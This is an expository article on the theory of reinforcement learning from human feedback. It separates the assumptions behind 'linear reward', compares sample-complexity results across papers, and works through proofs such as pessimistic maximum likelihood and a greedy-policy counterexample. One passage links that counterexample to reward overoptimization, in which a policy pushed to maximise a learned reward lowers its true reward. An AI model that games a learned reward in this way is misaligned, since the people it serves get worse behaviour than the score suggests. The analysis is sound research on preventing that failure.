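# General Trajectory-Wise Rewards and the Linear-Reward Assumption in the Theory of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

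## Trajectories, comparisons and what "linear reward" assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train a computer system when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula to score it. People compare pairs of outputs, a statistical model turns their choices into a numerical reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for behaviour with a high reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts how Christiano and colleagues in 2017 trained reward predictors for Atari games and simulated robots from human comparisons of short segments of behaviour. Developers of large language models have since made RLHF a standard stage of training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that comparisons are practical because an evaluator cannot give a paragraph of text a meaningful score but can usually tell which of two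 paragraphs is better.

Researchers in RLHF theory study how many comparisons an algorithm needs to find good behaviour. That number depends on what form the hidden reward may take. Much of the literature assumes a "linear reward", but the phrase often covers several assumptions, and a given proof may need only one or two of them. The differences between these assumptions matter because human judgements often concern how the parts of an output fit together. For example, a mathematical proof with one wrong step is much worse than a correct one, and some versions of the linear assumption exclude that judgement while others allow it.

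### Trajectories, policies and comparisons

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP) with a finite number of steps, H. An episode begins in a state s₁. At each step h the system takes an action a_h, and the next state follows a probability distribution that depends only on the current state and action. The full sequence τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H) is a trajectory. For a robot, the state might be its position and the action a motor command. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The trajectory is then the prompt plus the full response.

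A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action. A Markov policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened in the episode. The value of a policy, J(π), is the average reward r(τ) over the trajectories it produces.

In ordinary reinforcement learning the learner, which is the theorists' word for the algorithm that receives the data, observes a number after every action. In RLHF it observes two trajectories, τ₀ and τ₁, and a label for the one that a person preferred. Most theory connects the label to the hidden true reward r⋆ by an equation of this form:

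P(τ₁ preferred to τ₀) = Φ(r⋆(τ₁) − r⋆(τ₀))

Here Φ is the link function, an increasing function that turns a difference in reward into a probability. The Bradley–Terry model (1952) takes Φ to be the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Under this model, two trajectories with equal rewards each win half the time, a trajectory with one more unit of reward than its rival wins about 73% of comparisons, and one with two more units wins about 88%.

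### From comparisons to a policy

For language models, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, divide RLHF into four stages. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on example responses. They then collect preference data: for a prompt x, an annotator picks the better of two responses. The third stage fits a reward function by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the candidate r that makes the recorded labels most probable. With y₊ for the preferred response and y₋ for the other, the fitted reward minimises

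−Σ log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)),

where the sum runs over all comparisons. Only differences of reward between two responses enter this expression.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise the average fitted reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, usually the model from the first stage. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The maximising policy has the closed form π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to any other response by about 2.7 if β is 1, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1. A small β therefore makes the policy very sensitive to errors in the fitted reward.

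Several papers on sample size leave out the KL term and study only the reward. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) judge a fitted reward by the policy that picks the action with the highest estimated reward. They list the gap between this and real fine-tuning among their open problems.

In offline RLHF, the learner has a fixed set of comparisons, collected beforehand, perhaps on responses from the first-stage model, and cannot request more. It may choose behaviour that is rare in the data, where the fitted reward is little more than a guess. The theory therefore favours pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value across the rewards that fit the data. In online RLHF, the learner generates new trajectories with its current policy and requests new labels. It has to explore,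 so the theory mostly favours optimism, which directs the learner towards behaviour that might still turn out to be good.

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons or trajectories that suffices to bring the learned policy's value within ε of a target policy's value, usually with a stated high probability. The target may be the best possible policy or a weaker one. Many bounds say that the gap in value is at most c/√N after N comparisons, so c²/ε² comparisons suffice for a gap of ε, and halving ε quadruples that number. The papers differ in what goes into c: the number of steps, the size of the set of candidate rewards, how well the data represent the target policy, and the shape of the link.

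All these bounds require some form of realizability, the assumption that the true reward lies in the class of functions the learner considers. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) assumes that this holds exactly. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) allows the best candidate function a small error at each step, but the final guarantee then includes an amplified version of that error, which more data does not remove. For a linear reward, realizability means that some parameter vector reproduces the true reward.

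A larger class of reward functions is more likely to contain the true reward function, but searching it takes more data. Zhan and colleagues measure the size of a class by its bracketing number, the number of pairs of lower and upper bounds needed to enclose every candidate preference model to a given precision. Their sample complexity depends on the logarithm of this number. For linear rewards with d unknown parameters and a sigmoid link, the logarithm grows in proportion to d, up to a logarithmic factor. The method does not require a linear class, but the logarithm can be far larger for a class of large neural networks.

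### A whole response as one action

Theorists who study language models often treat the complete response as a single decision instead of modeling each token as a separate one. The problem then becomes a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context (the prompt), takes one action (the response) and receives feedback, and the episode ends. Chi and colleagues adopt this formulation for simplicity and point out that it is an MDP with H = 1. Zhu and colleagues derive it from InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022, whose annotators ranked responses based on the current prompt alone.

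The bandit simplification loses very little in a single-turn exchange. No outside input arrives during the response, so each new state is the old text plus one token, and there are no unknown transitions to learn. The annotator's label also covers the finished response as a whole. But the number of actions becomes enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 100 tokens allow about 10^470 different responses. Any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them, so the reward model has to generalise to responses that people have not compared. The bandit view fits less well when a user replies or a software tool returns a result partway through, because the next state is then uncertain and the learner must know or estimate how such events occur.

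The choice of H also changes what "linear reward" means. When H = 1, the complete response is a single action, so a reward that is linear in features of the prompt and response does not assume that each token contributes separately. It can still reflect judgements about the response's structure if the features capture that structure. Summing linear rewards over the steps of a trajectory adds the assumption that each step contributes separately to the total.

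If each action is a token and the state contains all the text so far, any reward on the finished response can be written as a sum of per-step rewards. Every step gets zero reward except the last, whose state and action together contain the whole response. Assuming that rewards add up over steps therefore restricts the reward only if the state omits part of the history, as a robot's position omits the route it took, or if the candidate per-step rewards are too simple to express a judgement of the whole text.

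### Four assumptions in one formula

Zhu and colleagues extend their bandit analysis to trajectories with a model in which all four assumptions appear together. Two trajectories start from the same state, and the probability that a person prefers the first is

σ( Σ_h ⟨θ, φ(s_h, a_h)⟩ − Σ_h ⟨θ, φ(s′_h, a′_h)⟩ ).

The inner products make each step's reward linear in known features φ. The sums make the trajectory's reward additive. The outer σ is the Bradley–Terry link. The probability refers to one label for a pair of complete trajectories, which fixes the granularity of the feedback. One can change any one of these four assumptions and keep the other three.

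**Linearity in known features.** A linear reward is an inner product ⟨θ, φ⟩ = θ₁φ₁ + … + θ_dφ_d, in which the learner knows the d features φ and has to learn only the weights θ. Most of the restriction comes from assuming that the features are known. Zhu and colleagues explain that, for a language model, φ usually comes from removing the last layer of the pre-trained network, so the reward model learns only a new last layer. They note in a footnote that InstructGPT's reward training can also adjust φ, but they hold it fixed to simplify the analysis. If φ is trained too, the reward is a neural network and the linear theory no longer describes it exactly.

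Every reward is linear in some features, because each possible trajectory can have its own coordinate, with θ listing the rewards. With these features, the dimension d equals the number of trajectories, and the linearity assumption excludes no reward. The assumption is informative only when d is small compared with the amount of data.

**Additivity.** An additive reward is a sum r₁(s₁, a₁) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H), where each term can be any function of the current state and action alone. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a neural network fitted to human comparisons of movement clips with the Bradley–Terry model. The network scores each step of a clip and aggregates the scores into one for the whole clip. When the aggregate is a plain sum, the reward is additive but not linear in known features.

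Classical dynamic programming works because rewards are additive. The future reward from a given state does not depend on how the system got there, so an algorithm can compute the best action at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the start. Zhan and colleagues recall the standard consequence that, with per-step rewards, the optimal policy is Markov and deterministic.

Suppose a light at the start of an episode is red or blue with equal probability. The first action has no effect, and the agent then reaches a second state that is the same in both cases, where it presses a red or a blue button. The reward is 1 if the button matches the light and 0 if it does not. A Markov policy's choice of button cannot depend on the light's colour, so it is right half the time, while a history-dependent policy can always be right. No sum of per-step rewards can represent this reward.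 In any such sum, the two matching cases would have the same total reward as the two mismatched cases, because both totals contain the same four terms, but here the totals are 2 and 0. The reward is still linear with d = 1, using a single feature that indicates whether the colours match. Adding the light's colour to the second state would make the reward additive but enlarge the state space.

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, build their theory on rewards of this kind. They assume a known feature vector φ(τ) for the complete trajectory and an unknown weight vector, and treat the sum of per-step features as a special case. They accept that, with such rewards, the best policy may depend on the history, which greatly enlarges the set of policies a proof has to handle.

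**The link function.** The Bradley–Terry model describes how people choose given their rewards, but makes no assumption about how those rewards arise. Zhan and colleagues allow any increasing link that the learner knows, commonly the sigmoid, though the information gained from a comparison then depends on how flat the link is. Zhu and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings of several responses. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) covers both Bradley–Terry preferences and a general preference model that has no underlying reward and can therefore describe cyclic preferences.

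An analysis can also assume a linear reward without using a link function. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (January 2026), Li, Yi and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in fixed features of the prompt and response, which they call a "widely used" assumption. They let the learner see the true reward of each response, so the analysis involves no comparisons.

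**The granularity of feedback.** Process feedback gives a reward label for every step, while outcome feedback gives one label, either a score or a comparison, after the trajectory ends. In the definitions of Chen and colleagues, process feedback consists of H noisy numbers whose averages are the per-step rewards, and outcome feedback is a single noisy number whose average is the sum of those rewards. The reward function is the same in both cases. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) give examples of datasets that record only outcomes, such as whether a proof was accepted, whether a patient recovered, or which of two finished trajectories a person liked better.

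Annotators can also compare two actions in the same state. Zhu and colleagues model that choice with the optimal Q-function, the expected total reward from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. For these comparisons, they assume that the Q-function is linear in the features, which does not generally follow from a linear per-step reward.

The first two assumptions describe the reward itself, and they give four combinations.

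| | Additive over steps | Not additive over steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear in known features** | A weighted sum of known features at each step, added up over the trajectory, as in the trajectory model of Zhu and colleagues | A weighted sum of known features of the whole trajectory, as in Pacchiano and colleagues; for instance, whether the button matches the light |
| **Not linear in known features** | A neural network that scores each state and action, with the scores added up; Chen and colleagues allow any such class of per-step rewards | The all-success rule of Ren and Xie: the product of unknown per-step rewards of 0 or 1 |

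In the all-success case, a trajectory has value 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. This rule is not additive. With two steps, an additive rule would give success–success and failure–failure the same combined value as success–failure and failure–success, but here the totals are 1 and 0. Treating the rule as linear is not useful either. Depending on which steps count as successes, any one trajectory can be the only one with a nonzero value, so a feature vector that made all these rules linear would need as many coordinates as there are possible trajectories.

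Which row a reward falls in depends on what the learner knows. If the learner had the correct list of successful steps, the product would be a known feature, and the reward would be linear with d = 1.

### Two meanings of "trajectory-wise reward"

The phrase "trajectory-wise reward" has two senses in this literature, and researchers seldom specify which one they mean. Zhan and colleagues use it to describe the form of the reward. Their reward function r⋆ assigns a number to a complete trajectory, with the sum of per-step rewards as a special case. They search over all history-dependent policies because the optimal policy generally needs the history.

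*Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning With Trajectory-Wise Reward* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term "trajectory-wise reward", but for what the learner observes. The paper assumes that the reward is a sum of per-step rewards, an assumption Zhan and colleagues drop, and that the learner sees only the total at the end. Its examples are totals, such as the energy a car consumes on a drive or the clicks on an advertisement over a period of time.

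The algorithm of Xu and colleagues, called PARTED, relies on the sum from its first step. In the linear version, each step h has its own unknown weights θ_h, so there are dH numbers to estimate. PARTED chooses them by least squares, minimising

Σ_τ ( Σ_h ⟨φ(s_h, a_h), θ_h⟩ − r(τ) )²

plus a regularization term that keeps the estimates stable. The result is a proxy reward for every step. PARTED then works backwards from the last step, as in dynamic programming, with the proxy rewards in place of the observed rewards that it lacks and with a second regression to estimate the value of the next state.

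Before choosing actions, PARTED subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty in both estimates. The penalty for the proxy rewards needs care because the data record only total rewards. PARTED stacks the features of all H steps into one long vector per trajectory, computes how these vectors vary across the dataset, and uses that variation to measure how precisely the data determine the reward of a single step. If the features at two steps always rose and fell together in the data, PARTED could not separate their contributions from the totals, and the penalty would stay large.

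In linear MDPs, where both transitions and rewards are linear in the known features, Xu and colleagues bound the gap to the optimal policy by order dH³/√N for N trajectories, up to logarithmic factors, so about d²H⁶/ε² trajectories are enough for a gap of ε. They also give a version with neural networks, in which an "effective dimension" of the network replaces the number of features.

This procedure does not carry over to rewards that are not sums of per-step rewards. If PARTED received data from the light-and-button example, with all four combinations of light and button equally common and with features that identify each state and action, the best additive fit to the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 would be the constant ½. The proxy rewards would then rank the two buttons equally, and more data would not change this. A guarantee for "trajectory-wise reward" in the sense of Xu and colleagues is therefore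 not evidence that an algorithm can learn a trajectory-wise reward in the sense of Zhan and colleagues. The quickest way to tell the two senses apart is to check whether a paper's definition of a policy's value contains a sum of per-step rewards. If it does, only the observation is trajectory-wise, and the reward itself is additive.

### Where the main papers stand

The table lists each work by its assumptions. "Score" means a number for the whole trajectory or response.

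| Work | Form of the reward | Link | Feedback | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Linear; one step, or additive over steps | Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce | Comparisons or rankings | Offline |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Linear in features of the whole trajectory | Bradley–Terry | Comparisons | Online |
| Zhan and colleagues | Any function of the trajectory within a chosen class | Any known increasing link | Comparisons | Offline |
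| Xu and colleagues | Additive; linear or neural | None | Scores | Offline |
| Chen and colleagues | Additive; any chosen class per step | None for scores; Bradley–Terry for comparisons | Scores, then comparisons | Online |
| Ren and Xie | Additive, then a known aggregation rule | None for scores; Bradley–Terry for comparisons | Scores, then comparisons in the additive case | Offline |

Chen and colleagues observe that earlier work on learning from outcomes concentrated on linear rewards, and they present general function classes as their advance. They relax linearity but keep additivity, since their per-step rewards may be any functions in the chosen class but are still summed over the trajectory. Ren and Xie do the same for offline data in the first part of their paper. In the second part, they replace the sum with another aggregation rule, such as the product when every step must succeed.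 The learner knows this rule but not the per-step rewards. This departs from additivity less than the setting of Zhan and colleagues, where the reward is an arbitrary function of the trajectory and per-step rewards need not exist.

Few pairs of papers differ in only one column, so a difference between two bounds seldom shows the effect of a single assumption. The offline results of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhan and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. Both use fixed data and pairwise labels, and Zhan and colleagues report that their more general guarantee recovers the earlier one when the reward is linear.

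## What the linear assumption makes possible

When the reward is linear, the rewards of all responses depend on the same d weights, so each comparison also gives the learner information about responses that nobody has compared. Zhu and colleagues analyzed how much the learner can infer this way, first for a single step and then for trajectories. Their proofs use linearity separately in fitting the reward, measuring the uncertainty, evaluating a policy and adding up rewards over steps.

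### Fitting the weights

In the one-step setting, a person sees two responses to the same prompt, response 0 and response 1. For comparison i, let x_i be the features of response 1 minus those of response 0, and let z_i be +1 if the person preferred response 1 and −1 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model the label has probability σ(z_i⟨θ, x_i⟩), so maximum likelihood over n comparisons minimises

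ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σ_i log σ(z_i⟨θ, x_i⟩).

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, without an intercept. The function −log σ is convex and its argument is linear in θ, so ℓ is convex too, and any local minimum is a global one. Its matrix of second derivatives is

∇²ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i σ′(⟨θ, x_i⟩) x_i x_iᵀ,

where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The labels have dropped out, so the curvature of ℓ depends only on θ and on which pairs people compared.

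Zhu and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than L and that θ is no longer than B. Reward differences then lie between −2LB and 2LB, where the slope of the sigmoid is at least 1/κ, with κ = 2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB). This κ is the link constant, and it grows exponentially with LB. (The lemma as printed has LB in the exponents, but its proof gives 2LB.)

The rest of the curvature comes from the data covariance,

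Σ_D = (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ,

a d × d matrix that records how often and how strongly the compared pairs differ in each direction of feature space. It also defines a way to measure the length of a vector u, the Σ_D norm:

‖u‖²_{Σ_D} = uᵀ Σ_D u = (1/n) Σ_i ⟨u, x_i⟩².

If u is the estimation error θ̂ − θ⋆, this quantity is the mean squared error in the predicted reward differences over the pairs in the data. Error along a direction in which no compared pair differs contributes nothing, because the comparisons provide no information about the weight in that direction.

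The estimation bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_{Σ_D} ≤ C κ √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

for some universal constant C. The proof balances noise against curvature. At θ⋆, the gradient of ℓ is an average of the vectors x_i, each multiplied by a random error with mean zero. These errors spread over d directions, and the gradient's size, in units that match Σ_D, is about √(d/n). Away from θ⋆, the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least Σ_D/κ. The minimiser cannot lie beyond the distance at which this curvature outweighs the gradient, and that distance is the bound. The number of possible responses does not appear in it.

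### A formula for the worst case

The estimation bound gives the learner a confidence set, which contains every θ within a distance f of θ̂. Some directions may have no data at all, so Zhu and colleagues measure the distance with Σ_D + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. The radius becomes

f = C √(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²).

The set is an ellipsoid centred on θ̂, and it is longest in the directions that the comparisons test least. Suppose that responses have two features, politeness and accuracy. The two responses differ by one unit of politeness alone in 99% of comparisons, and by one unit of accuracy alone in the other 1%. With f = 0.1 and a negligible λ, the learner knows the weight on politeness to within about 0.1, but the weight on accuracy only to within 1.

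With a linear reward, the value of a policy depends on the policy only through d numbers, its average features z_π = E[φ(s, π(s))], where the average runs over prompts. The value is ⟨θ, z_π⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest value over the ellipsoid is

⟨θ̂, z_π⟩ − f · ‖(Σ_D + λI)^(−1/2) z_π‖.

The first term is the estimated value, and the second is a penalty that is large when few comparisons tested the direction of the policy's average features. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic MLE (maximum likelihood estimation), picks the policy that maximises this expression. A nonlinear class of rewards generally has no such formula, so the learner would have to solve a separate minimisation over rewards for every policy it considers.

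The guarantee for the chosen policy π̂ is

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f · ‖(Σ_D + λI)^(−1/2) z_π⋆‖,

where π⋆ is the optimal policy. To see why, suppose that θ⋆ lies in the ellipsoid. Then the true value of π̂ is at least its worst-case value, which is at least the worst-case value of π⋆, since the algorithm picked the maximiser. The loss is therefore no larger than the difference between the true value and the worst-case value of π⋆. Errors about all other policies drop out of the bound, and the data only have to cover what π⋆ does. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π⋆, which helps if the data cover a good policy better than they cover the best one.

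If the coverage factor on the right stays bounded and λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the loss falls as √(d/n). No algorithm can improve on this rate for the hardest problems. Zhu and colleagues consider all problems in which the coverage factor, with λ = 0, is at most Λ. When d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n is at least a constant times dΛ², they construct features for which every algorithm has a loss of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on at least one of these problems.

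The lower-bound construction has d/3 prompts with three responses each. For each prompt, one response is better or worse than a well-tested alternative by a small amount Δ, and it appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons. When Δ is of order Λ√(d/n), one cannot reliably tell from the data which case holds, and a wrong guess means choosing a response that is worse by Δ. The upper and lower bounds therefore depend on d, n and Λ in the same way. Only the upper bound depends on κ, which the paper treats as a constant when it calls the algorithm optimal.

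### Where the greedy policy fails

A simpler algorithm would skip the penalty and pick the action with the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with a single prompt in which this greedy policy fails no matter how many comparisons the learner has. The true weights are θ⋆ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and there are four actions.

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
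| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

No comparison includes a₄, the best action, but the learner can still estimate its reward, θ₂, because the comparisons of a₁ with a₂ depend only on that weight. The estimate of θ₁ depends on only one comparison, a₂ with a₃. The worse action, a₂, wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. When it does, maximum likelihood normally makes the estimate of θ₁ positive, which ranks a₁ above a₄ because these two actions differ only in the first feature. The greedy policy then picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. Increasing n only adds comparisons of a₁ with a₂, which cannot correct the estimate of θ₁.

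Zhu and colleagues state that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof uses a concentration step that holds for n above 500, but the claim is also true for smaller samples. Under the paper's limits on θ in this example (length at most 2, coordinates summing to zero), a win for a₂ always makes θ₁ positive if a₁ wins at most 80% of its comparisons with a₂. At n = 2, a win for a₂ makes θ₁ positive even if a₁ wins more than 80%, and from n = 3 onwards the probability that a₁ wins more than 80% is at most 28%. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.19.

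Pessimistic MLE avoids the mistake because its penalty is larger in directions with fewer comparisons. In Σ_D, the entry for θ₂ is (n − 1)/n and the entry for θ₁ is 1/n, so the penalty is about f for a₄ but about f√n for a₁ and a₂. Since f shrinks as 1/√n, the penalty on a₄ vanishes with more data, while the penalty on a₁ and a₂ stays large enough to cancel their inflated estimates. Action a₃ has no penalty because its features are all zero, so with little data the algorithm can choose it for a loss of only 0.1. The algorithm's loss is guaranteed to be at most C log(1/δ)/√n with probability at least 1 − δ.

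This is consistent with the estimation bound. An error of 2 in θ₁ adds only about 2/√n to the Σ_D norm, so θ̂ converges in that norm even though the weight that determines the policy can remain wrong. In simulations of this example, with n between 10 and 500 and 100 runs at each sample size, Zhu and colleagues found that the estimation error fell and the loss of the pessimistic policy approached zero, while the greedy policy stayed poor.

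They connect the failure to Gao and colleagues' 2022 observation that the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy is trained to increase the learned reward. The example proves that training a policy on a reward learned by maximum likelihood can fail in this way. Experiments on language models would be needed to establish whether rarely tested directions explain the decline there, since the example has only four actions.

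### Why the algorithm subtracts a reference vector

Comparisons depend only on differences between feature vectors, but the penalty above depends on the vectors themselves. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions, a₀ with features (1, 1) and a₁ with features (1, 0). Every comparison between them has a feature difference of (0, 1) or (0, −1), so Σ_D has a 1 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. Because the first feature is the same for both actions, its weight cannot affect the choice between them, and the data contain no information about it.

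The penalty charges for this ignorance anyway. For a₀, the factor that multiplies f is

√(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)),

which is about 10 for λ = 0.01 and grows without limit as λ approaches zero. A larger λ does not help, because f itself contains λB². The product of the two is at least CB for every choice of λ and n, so the guarantee would never improve beyond that level, however much data the learner had.

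The remedy is to subtract a fixed reference vector v from every feature vector. This changes the rewards of all actions by the same amount, ⟨θ, v⟩, so their order stays the same for every θ. With v = (1, 0), the features of a₀ become (0, 1), and the factor falls to 1/√(1 + λ), which is below 1. The full algorithm uses z_π − v in place of z_π in both the worst-case value and the guarantee. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

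### Adding up rewards over a trajectory

Suppose now that people compare two trajectories, and that the reward at every step is linear with the same weights θ. The total reward of a trajectory is

Σ_h ⟨θ, φ(s_h, a_h)⟩ = ⟨θ, Σ_h φ(s_h, a_h)⟩ = ⟨θ, ψ(τ)⟩,

where ψ(τ) is the sum of the feature vectors along the trajectory. A sum of linear rewards is again a linear reward, with the same weights and the same d. If x_i stands for the difference between the summed features of two trajectories, the likelihood, the data covariance and the estimation proof all carry over from the one-step case.

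A trajectory of 1,000 steps with 50 features therefore has 50 unknown weights, the same number as a single step, if all steps share the same weights. In the model of Xu and colleagues, each step has its own weights, so there are dH unknowns. Even with shared weights, trajectory length affects the bound through κ, because total rewards can differ by up to 2HLB.

This property is called closure under summation, and nonlinear classes generally lack it. Suppose that each step has one feature u, and that its reward is 1 if u reaches an unknown threshold θ and 0 otherwise. In a single step, a larger u is never worse, whatever the threshold. But if one two-step trajectory has features 1 and 3 and another has features 2 and 2, which one is better depends on the threshold, even though both sum to 4. Their total rewards are 1 and 2 if the threshold is 1.5, but 1 and 0 if it is 2.5.

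The summed feature no longer determines the reward, and which trajectory is better depends on the threshold in a way that never happens with single steps. A learner can still fit the model because it has only one unknown number. But a bound for one-step thresholds does not automatically apply to their sums, and the learner has to keep every step's features for each trajectory instead of only their sum. A neural network that scores each step has the same difficulty on a larger scale.

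The trajectory result uses linearity to estimate the reward and additivity to evaluate policies. The estimation bound requires ψ(τ) to be known and bounded, but it also holds when ψ(τ) is not a sum over steps, for example when it records whether a button press matches an earlier light. When ψ(τ) is a sum, the learner can compute its average under a policy, z_π, using only how often the policy reaches each state and action at each step. For a feature that links distant steps, the learner needs the joint distribution of what happens at those steps.

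Zhu and colleagues extend the policy guarantee to trajectories by also assuming that the learner knows the transition probabilities. Their bound for trajectories therefore covers the comparisons needed to learn the reward, but not the data needed to learn those probabilities.

Zhu and colleagues also treat the case in which people compare single actions by their long-run consequences and the optimal Q-function is linear. The estimate of θ is as accurate as before, but pessimism is harder because it requires a lower bound on the value of each candidate policy, while these labels give information only about the value of an action followed by optimal behaviour. The greedy policy is good enough if the data cover all directions in feature space well. They leave the problem open for data with poor coverage.

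### Fixed features and rewards that do not fit

Zhu and colleagues analyse the case where the pre-trained network is frozen and only a new last layer is trained. Here d is the width of the last hidden layer, often a few thousand, while the full network may have billions of parameters. Training the new layer is then a convex problem, and the confidence set has an explicit formula.

If training also changes φ, every feature difference x_i and Σ_D change too. An ellipsoid computed from the old features then measures uncertainty in coordinates that the reward model no longer uses. Zhu and colleagues list a valid confidence bound for slowly changing features as an open problem, and say that their algorithm may be impossible to implement directly when the reward is a neural network. In their view, the usual penalty for moving away from the first-stage model is a practical substitute, since it also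 keeps the policy close to behaviour that the data cover.

The other limit is that there may be no θ that reproduces the true reward. Suppose that the only feature of a response is its length, and that responses of length 1, 2 and 10 have true rewards of 0, 1 and −5. People compare only the first two. The fitted weight approaches 1, so the model ranks the response of length 10 far above the others. Pessimism does not prevent this error. The model has only one weight, and comparing lengths 1 and 2 is enough to estimate it precisely, so the penalty on length 10 shrinks to zero as n grows and the learner picks the worst response. Generalising to responses that nobody has compared made a₄ learnable in the earlier example, but it is harmful here because the reward is not linear in length.

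### What happens to the bound without linearity

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues replace ⟨θ, φ⟩ with a smooth function r_θ whose values, gradients and second derivatives have limits α₀, α₁ and α₂. The gradient of the reward at θ⋆ takes over the role of the features in Σ_D. Let g_i(θ) be the difference in reward between the two responses in comparison i, y_i the label (1 if the person preferred response 1, 0 otherwise) and p_i the probability that the model gives to y_i = 1. The second-derivative matrix of the loss then has an extra term,

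−(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − p_i) ∇²g_i(θ),

which is zero for a linear reward. Here it can be negative in some directions, so the loss need not be convex. Zhu and colleagues bound this term by its largest possible size and arrive at an estimation error of at most

C √(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + (λ + κα₂ + α₁α₂B)B²).

When α₂ = 0, this bound reduces to the linear one. Otherwise, the terms containing α₂ do not vanish as n grows, and the paper leaves open how to remove them.

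The leftover error comes from the method of proof and does not show that a nonlinear reward cannot be learned from comparisons. The same appendix shows that θ⋆ still minimises the expected loss for nonlinear rewards, although other minimisers may exist. The errors y_i − p_i also have mean zero at θ⋆, so the extra term averages out over many comparisons, but a worst-case bound on its size does not account for this averaging.

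In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) obtain a bound that does go to zero for smooth nonlinear rewards, including rewards defined on complete trajectories. A term that reflects the second derivatives shrinks as 1/√n. However, the result requires more conditions. The second derivatives must themselves change smoothly, n must exceed an unspecified threshold, the set of allowed parameters must be small enough, and the gradients of the reward differences must span all d parameter directions.

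That last condition is hard for neural networks to meet. The gradients from n comparisons span at most n directions, so a reward model with more trainable parameters than comparisons cannot meet it. A network frozen except for a few thousand weights can meet it. For small smooth models, the result therefore closes the gap that Zhu and colleagues left, but it does not cover training all of a large network.

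### Why recent papers still use it

Some recent work keeps the linear model because it permits sharper results. In *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen and Tan (2024) adopt the one-step setting of Zhu and colleagues, citing reward models trained on the features of pre-trained language models as motivation. They prove that, on a fixed problem where each prompt has a single best response, the expected loss can fall exponentially in n if the comparisons cover the necessary feature differences.

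Their algorithm relies on reward differences adding up in the same way as feature differences. For each pair that people compared, it estimates the reward difference by taking the log-odds of the observed win rate. For any other pair, it writes the feature difference as a weighted sum of the compared ones and combines the estimated reward differences with the same weights. If several sets of weights work, it uses the one that minimises a measure of the variance. With a nonlinear reward, the weights that combine the feature differences would not generally give the correct reward difference.

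The exponential rate is compatible with the lower bound of order √(d/n). In the construction behind that bound, the advantage of the best response shrinks as n grows, so more data never makes that response easy to identify. Chen and Tan hold the problem fixed, so the gap between the best response and the next best stays the same, and mistakes become rare once the estimates are more precise than that gap. Their rate is slow if the gap is small.

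Other papers assume linearity only in the proof, so the algorithm itself does not depend on it. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs no confidence set, because such sets are hard to build for large neural networks. The offline version minimises ℓ(r) + α · J⋆(r), where α is a positive constant and J⋆(r) is the highest value, after the KL penalty, that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. The second term penalises rewards that allow very high values, which is a form of pessimism.

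The method also requires the reward to average zero under a fixed calibration policy. This fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, much as the reference vector does for Zhu and colleagues. The resulting objective can train a language model directly, and Cen and colleagues report improvements on summarisation and question answering. But the theoretical guarantees in the February 2025 revision are "under linear function approximation", so they do not cover the neural networks in the experiments.

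## What the Bradley–Terry model adds and costs

The Bradley–Terry model works with any reward on a complete trajectory, linear or not. A theory can therefore keep the model without assuming that the reward is linear, and the results of Zhan and colleagues cover this case.

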